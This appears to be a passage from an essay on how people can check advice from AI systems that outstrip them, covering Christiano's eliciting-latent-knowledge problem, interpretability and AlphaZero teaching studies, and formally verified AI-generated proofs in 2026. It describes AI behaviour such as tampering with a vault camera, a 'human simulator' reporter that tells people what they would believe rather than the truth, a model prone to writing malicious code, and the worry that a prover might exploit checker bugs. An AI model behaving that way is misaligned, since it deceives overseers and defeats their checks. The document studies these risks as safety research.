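*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) examines the same gap by considering what the adviser represents internally. It starts with a model that predicts what someone called Alice will say next. Anyone can check the predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, but it has no way to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?", and nobody could check the answer if it gave one.

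Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives them checkable answers also happens to supply it. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly. Christiano considers this kind of transfer unreliable. He calls all other information inaccessible.

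*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, where engineers train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. Astronomers can check each prediction by observing the planets, but they learn nothing about gravity from it. Like the chess endgame tables, the model gives answers that people can check but don't understand. This becomes a problem for questions that observation can't answer in time, such as whether an asteroid will hit the Earth in eighty years.

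Christiano worries less about scientific hypotheses than about intuitions, because hypotheses are usually simple. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but be able to say only that such feelings have been reliable in the past. Anyone who acts on this is trusting the programmer. A cautious institution could refuse all advice of that kind, but Christiano expects that doing so would harm it badly. He imagines a company that bases every decision on tests of easily measured quantities. It would use up whatever it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and its ability to hire. He offers this example as an aid to intuition, and it isn't evidence of how large the harm would be.

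### The guarded diamond

A year later, Christiano turned the problem into a thought experiment with two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and a vast array of mechanical devices that no person knows how to operate well. An AI system runs them as follows:

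1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge samples of predicted footage, and engineers train a model to imitate their judgements.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions on the predictor.
4. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage the imitation model rates best.

People can't follow the more complicated sequences, but they can look at the footage. However, a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room, and the footage would still look perfect. Extra cameras help only until some sequence fools those too.

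The predictor's calculations must still reflect the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. People want to ask whether the diamond is still in the room, and that question needs no new concepts. An honest "no" would be enough for them to reject the plan even if they never understood how the trick worked, so the gap in knowledge would do no harm.

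To get such answers, engineers could add a component that Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The engineers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases that people can't judge.

This training could produce two quite different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A "direct translator" would search those points for the diamond and report its location in human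 terms. A "human simulator" would use only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and report that.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsy, obvious tampering | A diamond and signs of tampering | No | No |
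| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can contain reliable labels only for cases like the first three, where the two reporters give identical answers. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the data, so these answers give training no basis for favoring the translator. Human labeling mistakes even favor the simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 cases, a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 10,000, while a perfect translator scores 9,950. Adding cases like the last row, labeled as a person would label them, would also reward the simulator.

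Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a language model that always answers with what its questioner is most likely to believe. When he asks for an important superintelligent insight, it answers that the people he already dislikes are to blame for all problems, and he is delighted. Consulting such a simulator gives people back their own judgement, perhaps a more careful version of it, but adds nothing in the cases where they needed help.

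### Why better training data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would favour the translator. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage with what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws a person might exploit. An observer who thinks of only three will usually miss the one the operator used, so a simulator of that observer would give wrong answers and score poorly in training. But training might then produce a simulator of a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. That simulator would agree with the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

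AI assistants could help people to learn the physics first. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest, but object that training a predictor may take fewer resources than gaining knowledge by doing science. They compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more resources to train. If people could use only slightly more resources than the predictor needed, their understanding would fall behind the predictor's knowledge.

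People might also search directly for the world model that makes the best predictions and adopt it as their own. In the worst case, that model has no variables for "diamond" or "robber", so people who used it could no longer answer the question they cared about.

Since engineers can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, they could penalise the simulator for how it works. One option is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole human world model, while the translator needs only the correspondences between human concepts and the predictor's variables. This favours the translator at first, but the correspondences may grow more complicated as the predictor does, while the human model stays the same size. With a sufficiently advanced predictor, the penalty could favour the simulator instead. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing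 time, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. However, for every penalty they considered, they found an objection they couldn't answer.

Christiano and colleagues reject any training strategy for which they can imagine a case where it fails. Such a case shows that training on human judgements doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but gives little evidence of how often it would produce a dishonest one. They write that it isn't obvious which kind training would produce. Much depends on how far the predictor's variables differ from human concepts. A predictor whose variables described atoms might be awkward to translate, but they are far more worried about messy mismatches, where a person looking inside the model wouldn't recognise anything as a concept.

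### A conjecture about how concepts change with capability

One guess about the size of this mismatch came from Chris Olah, who at the time led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), with a warning that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. On this view, the ease with which people understand a model's concepts falls, rises and falls again as models become more capable:

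- Very simple models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for example, each coefficient gives the effect of one factor.
- Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need, and make do with muddled ones.
- More capable models have crisper concepts, and this continues until about human level.
- Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become alien.

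The rise in Olah's curve had some support, because he had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the less capable AlexNet. The final fall was a conjecture without a similar observation to support it. Hubinger suspected that the fall might only reflect the assumption that people read models without help, and that with AI help their understanding could keep rising, or at least level off. If Olah's curve is right, looking inside a model would become less useful at about the point where its advice became hardest to judge.

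### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess lets researchers study AI that far exceeds human ability, since the best programs have been superhuman for decades. AlphaZero is especially suitable because it learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

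A neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. They took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the relevant knowledge had to come late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a concept vector v by solving

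minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t steps of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those of an inferior one. The constraint makes the concept at least as strongly present throughout the preferred line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, keeps the vector simple. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid.

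Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. For the first filter, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts it could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

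The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network. In one late layer, activations from the human positions spanned 7,857 dimensions, and those from AlphaZero's spanned 8,269. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's dimensions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept could therefore count as "new" even if it appeared in human games, as long as they expressed it less well than AlphaZero's did.

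One of the surviving concepts combined improving a player's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, even though human players learn to keep the king safe. A grandmaster called this "not natural". In another position, the plan allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and then continue quietly developing pieces. The elements were familiar, but AlphaZero weighed them differently from people who had learned chess through rules of thumb.

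The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They saw four puzzles per concept at each stage and received no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The last column of the table gives the counts that the published percentages imply.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Puzzles solved |
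|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one by only a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. When Schut and colleagues taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters also did not learn every concept. One found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle after studying the concept. Players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then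 chose a different one.

The study is good evidence that a superhuman system can have some knowledge that experts lack but can quickly begin to learn. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is like this, because the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters could check AlphaZero's advice. If choosing a different move counts as rejecting that advice, their false-alarm rate, the share of good advice they rejected, fell from 75% before studying to 54% afterwards. Their detection rate, the share of bad advice they would reject, is unknown because the puzzles contained no bad advice from AlphaZero. People who learn to think like their adviser may also learn its mistakes.

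### Evidence that models share concepts

AlphaZero is also evidence against a very wide gap. Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it was trained without human games. Some concepts may be useful to anything that plays chess well.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola suggest that AI models in general converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To measure this, a researcher can take a captioned picture, list the pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to it, list the captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption, and count how many of the listed captions belong to the listed pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision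 models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot or a little.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the internal representations of different text models without any matched pairs of examples. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a direct translator, since it suggests that structure alone can sometimes reveal which representation corresponds to which. But Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the models being compared. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours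 remained.

Even strong convergence among models would not by itself make their concepts understandable to people. Most of the models in these comparisons learned from text and pictures that people made, so they probably share some human concepts. If better models converge because they all describe reality more accurately, then models far beyond human level might converge on concepts that no person has, and Olah's final fall in interpretability could happen to all of them at once.

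### Concepts that a model can put into words

What matters for advice is whether a model reasons with concepts that it can express, and Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, reads the activity inside the model, as opposed to the reasoning text that the model writes out. For each layer of the network, they calculate

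J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

where h_layer holds the activations at that layer and h_final those at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word. The derivative measures how a small change at the earlier layer would alter what the model goes on to write, both immediately and later in the text. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, as distinct from what it happens to say in one context. Applying J to a particular activation then gives a ranked list of words.

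The words often name things found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the words included "halfway" and "done". In a model they had trained to be prone to writing malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". Only a few such concepts are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

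Another experiment supports the idea that the model uses these concepts in its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the concepts the training had implanted largely undid the improvement.

These results are evidence against the worst case, in which a model does its hardest thinking in concepts that have no words, but a large gap could remain. Gurnee and colleagues find that most of the model's processing lies outside this small set and that the model can't report it. In its basic form, the lens also detects only concepts that match a single token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary), so it could not find a concept for which people have no word. The model may also reach a familiar concept through an unfamiliar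 process. For example, the lens showed Sonnet 4.5 identifying what a protein does from its raw sequence. A biologist can read the name of the function and still not know which features of the sequence indicated it.

### Whether people could learn any concept

Philosophers disagree about whether some ideas are permanently beyond human minds. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that none are. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people are universal in a similar way, and calls them "universal explainers". The only limits on what they can understand would then be speed and memory, which they can extend with machines. On this view, no AI could have an explanation that people could not, in principle, understand.

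Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn sees no reason to assume that people can understand everything, and he suspects that the link between brain and consciousness is closed to them.

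Deutsch can reply that rats and monkeys don't create explanations at all, so they tell us little about a species that does. The dispute is then about whether the ability to carry out any computation is enough to understand any idea. With unlimited paper, a person could work through every step of a program that modelled an alien mind without understanding anything that mind understood. *Strong uncontainability* sets this case aside as trivial and leaves open whether some useful domains are beyond human understanding.

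Experiments are unlikely to settle whether people can learn every concept an AI system uses. The grandmasters' progress shows only that people can learn some of them, and if a lesson fails, a longer or better one might have worked. But checking advice doesn't require an answer to that question. Even if Deutsch is right and the water company's chemist can learn any chemistry the AI system uses, she still has to learn it before the company decides in March.

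How long such learning takes is an empirical question, but there are reasons for hope. An early version of AlphaZero needed only 50 rounds of training on well-chosen positions to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play, so teaching can take far less training than discovery. However, that version shared its teacher's design, and a human learner would not. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who give us the code of the simulation we live in. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules, yet might learn to recognise everyday objects in the code within a few years. That would be a major scientific achievement, but far too slow for checking most advice.

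The pace of new concepts also matters. If the chemist can spare 400 hours a year for study and each new concept takes her 40, she can learn ten a year. An adviser whose recommendations draw on twenty new concepts a year will leave her further behind every year, although she could learn any one of them. The company could hire a second chemist and divide the concepts between the two, but then neither could follow an argument that used all of them. The AI system itself would probably teach them, so they would also have to check its lessons. They could check a lesson about a new chemical reaction in a laboratory.

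## Supporting arguments too long for a person to read

The water company's chemist could know every concept in an argument and still be unable to check it because it is too long. Suppose the AI system supports its choice of corrosion inhibitor with a 40,000-page derivation, any page of which she can follow. At twenty pages every working day, she would need about eight years to read it. Mathematics shows the effect of length most clearly, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct. It also offers a remedy. In November 2026, people used it to confirm a proof within a day, though none of them had read the proof.

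### Surveyable proofs

The difficulty became famous with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They reduced all possible maps to a list of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer took over a thousand hours to check them all, which no person could repeat by hand.

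In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning short and clear enough for one person to follow all of it. He argued that Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable, and that anyone who accepted it was relying partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius named Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later he starts announcing that a proof is too long to print and that he has checked it himself. The others can't always reconstruct his results, but they accept them because of his prestige, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

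Paul Teller replied in "Computer Proof" (1980) that a proof does not have to be surveyable to be a proof. People want surveyability because without it they seem unable to tell whether the proof is correct. If Teller is right, any other reliable way of checking a proof would do as well.

Some human proofs were already too long for one person to read. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who doubts that anybody has ever known the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in full detail. He says mathematicians accept the proof because the senior figures in the field do.

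In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 250 pages of text with some three gigabytes of programs and data. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. They were skilled enough to check any part of it but lacked the time to check it all.

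Hales decided that a machine should check the proof. In January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, and he finished it in August 2014. The wait was even longer for the four-colour theorem, which was proved in 1976 and formally verified in 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

### The results of 2026

Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results of very different lengths, and their length was a poor predictor of how hard they were to check.

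The shortest was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted in July after working with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. It says that if a certain determinant, built from the map's derivatives, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also undo the map. A person can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means that no formula can undo the map. This counterexample reportedly takes 216 characters to write down. It is a certificate, like the prime factors of a large number. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified it independently.

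Other disproofs need far more text. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. OpenAI announced in May that a language model had disproved this. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so disproving it takes a general argument rather than a single drawing. The disproof reportedly runs to about 125 pages, and nine mathematicians wrote a 19-page companion to it.

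In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof is in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines, and that it passed when community members ran it through checkers they had built themselves.

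OpenAI followed in October with 722 manuscripts at once. Understanding AI puts the count at 706 significant results, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, at 719 manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on one commentator's impression that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. A colleague of the commentator asked Claude for a better-written version of one paper and got it.

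On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading the Lean at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work, and ten seconds is probably far too little. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

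| Result | Released | Length | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | About 250 pages, plus three gigabytes of programs and data | Twelve referees over four years, then a formal proof completed in 2014 |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | Reportedly about 125 pages | Human reading, with a 19-page companion |
| Jacobian counterexample | July 2026 | Reportedly 216 characters | A calculation |
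| Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean | Several checkers |
| OpenAI's October release | October 2026 | 722 manuscripts | Formal proofs for many, human reading for the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | About 17 million lines of Lean | Several checkers, within a day |

On the day of Alpöge's release, mathematicians learned of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted without AI. Understanding AI gives its length as 900 pages and reports that mathematicians were still working through it. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives 940 pages and says Masullo considers it far from ready. Alpöge's much longer proof was quicker to check because it was in a language that a program could check. The comparison is unfair because Masullo's draft is unfinished, but the Kepler referees needed four years for a much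 shorter text.

### How a computer checks a formal proof

Lean works in two layers, as Xataka explains. A large outer layer translates what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into a very basic logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step against a fixed set of rules. A mistake in the outer layer may make a good proof fail, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a faulty step.

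For example, suppose the kernel has already accepted two facts. Fact a is that every whole number divisible by 4 is also divisible by 2. Fact b is that 12 is divisible by 4. Somebody now claims that 12 is divisible by 2 and offers this proof:

a 12 b

It means "apply a to the number 12, then supply b". The kernel checks that a applies to whole numbers and that 12 is a whole number, which gives "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is divisible by 2". It then checks that b is exactly the condition after "if", and that what remains is exactly the claim. If all these checks pass, later proofs may use the claim as a fact. Otherwise the kernel rejects the proof, even though the claim may be true.

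The kernel never has to process the whole argument at once, so a longer proof mostly just takes more computing time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks on the Riemann proof, which consists of 1,468,418 declarations (definitions and facts like the ones above). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that a checker called con-leche accepted them all in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about 7,500 declarations a second.

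A valid proof might still be a proof of the wrong thing. On 12 November, eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the non-profit developing Lean endorsed, answers them for Alpöge's proof:

1. Is the statement correct? Alpöge proved a version that was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and that experts had examined carefully.
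2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all got the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and draws only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

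The comparison in step 3 guards against one of the 175,187 files redefining a familiar term, such as "zeta function", whether as a trick or by accident. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

The exported file also protects against malicious code. A Lean file is a program, and *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in one can spoil the verification or destroy a user's files. The export holds only the logical content of the proof, about 62 gigabytes, and checkers read it without running any of Alpöge's code.

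Older versions of con-leche and a related checker declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Five files exceeded another checker's limit on computing steps, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these programs had found an error, so in the earlier model's terms these were false alarms. People resolved them within hours by looking at why each program had stopped.

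Anyone who doubts Sutherland can repeat his work. His instructions require roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, which a university department can easily provide.

### What people still have to check

Formal checking leaves people to judge the statement, the assumptions and the checker.

In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

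A number theorist can compare this statement with a textbook in a minute. The condition with n excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have long known about. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The reader also has to confirm that Mathlib defines ζ correctly, which takes longer.

A small slip in the statement could make the proof worthless. If the statement covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, it would be true and easy to prove, because the zeta function has no zeros there. Every checker would accept the proof, but it would establish nothing new.

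In this case there are good reasons to think the statement is right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof could yield other propositions known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test would probably expose a faulty definition.

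Other statements are harder to judge. In the summer of 2026, the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel had Claude formalise a new theorem from an article in financial mathematics. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) reports that this took three weeks and produced over 100,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle. Traytel describes himself as clueless about the field, and the main theorem has a rather complex statement. He can confirm that the proof is valid, but he would need an expert to tell him whether the formal theorem is the one in the article. Experts can disagree too, as they have over the Navier–Stokes result. Superinteressante reports a debate about whether OpenAI's proof answers the original question, which doesn't require anyone to dispute the proof's logic. Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, written in 2000, contains four versions,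 two of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid.

The assumptions are easier to check. A Lean proof can use anything its author declares to be an axiom, including the theorem itself, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland found only the three standard ones. Roughly, they state that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat each group of related objects as a single object. Most mathematicians use principles like these without comment.

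The checker itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and a short burst of discoveries followed in the kernel and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI system told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not seen a system try this unless somebody asked it to. But a search for anything that a checker will accept can also find flaws in the checker, just as the search through 1,000 proposals found the wrong ones that reviewers liked.

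Independent checkers reduce this risk, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Suppose each of three checkers has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented number) of accepting a particular faulty proof. If their bugs are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But they all implement Lean's logic, so a contradiction in that logic could let a false statement pass all of them. If the chance of that is one in 100,000, adding another hundred checkers can't bring the total risk below one in 100,000.

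Breitner designed con-leche with this problem in mind. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. That guarantee still depends on the ordinary chips that run con-leche and on somebody checking the formal proof. Claude worked on the Riemann proof, and Sutherland also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run his checks. A sceptic can avoid that overlap by running the checkers without any AI.

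Nobody has to check the argument itself, and at first nobody could have, including Alpöge, who released it. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). Unlike the Martians in Tymoczko's story, who had only Simon's word for his results, mathematicians did not need to take Alpöge's word, or Claude's, because they could run the proof-checking programs themselves, which people had built for checking proofs in general.

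### Whether somebody has to understand the proof

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, argues that checking is only one part of what mathematicians want. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the solution of a problem into five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody writes a clear account of it.
4. Other mathematicians digest the result and accept it.
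5. The field incorporates it into its definitive theory, in the form that students will learn.

AI speeds up some of these stages more than others, so Tao expects work to pile up between them, which he calls "proof indigestion". Unverified proofs may accumulate first. If formal checking clears that backlog, verified proofs will accumulate faster than anybody can explain them, and even well-explained ones will overwhelm the volunteers who referee for journals. As an early sign, he points to a website that collects Erdős's problems, which already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them admit they aren't qualified to do so.

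Better writing by AI would not entirely solve this. Tao points out that human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that these traces show readers where to slow down. An AI system may polish them away and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, leaving a proof that is pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

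His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification. By that standard the Riemann proof was incomplete when it appeared. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford noted that no human yet fully understood it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all.

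The reply is that people can use a certified truth without understanding why it is true. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof would confirm many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that trying every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough to test a number n, if a generalised form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's library also proves the generalised form Bach needed, which covers Dirichlet L-functions, so a programmer can now rely on this limit without reading the proof.

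But the programmer still has to know exactly which statement the checkers certified. In 1967, Christopher Hooley proved another famous conjecture, by Emil Artin, assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps the code, Alpöge's statements do not cover those functions. The hypothesis Hooley assumed and the one Alpöge's statements do cover are both called the "generalised Riemann hypothesis", so somebody who knew only the name might wrongly conclude that Hooley's result no longer depended on an assumption.

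This reply is largely convincing for a person who only wants to act on advice. Tao is describing the goals of mathematics, which include understanding and training the next generation, and a certificate that a theorem is true doesn't achieve those. A water company can use the right dose without knowing why it is right, but it still needs someone who understands enough to notice when a theorem is about a slightly different question from the one the company asked.

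Certification also made it easier to start understanding the proof. A checker can test the final theorem again after any change to the code, so people can simplify one part without first mastering the rest. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) describes how volunteers cut the proof from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million within days. A readable edition of about 478,000 lines, less than 3% of the original length, appeared on 25 November. Somebody at Anthropic had produced it with Claude. At ten seconds a line, one person could read it in about eight months.

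Mehta reports that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. At that ratio, Alpöge's original would correspond to about 8,300 pages and the readable edition to about 230. The ratio varies greatly between texts, so these page counts are rough. Still, they suggest that much of the original's length came from how Claude wrote the proof and may not be needed for the mathematics. Christiano's remedy of sending back an obscure answer worked here within five days.

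Progress then slowed. By 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes, yet the new edition still had about 480,000 lines. The number of declarations on which the final theorem depends had fallen by only 1.5%. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, thinks further progress needs a bigger idea, and he still doesn't find the proof elegant. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the code. As of December, no journal had published a complete account for human readers.

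### Arguments without a formal statement

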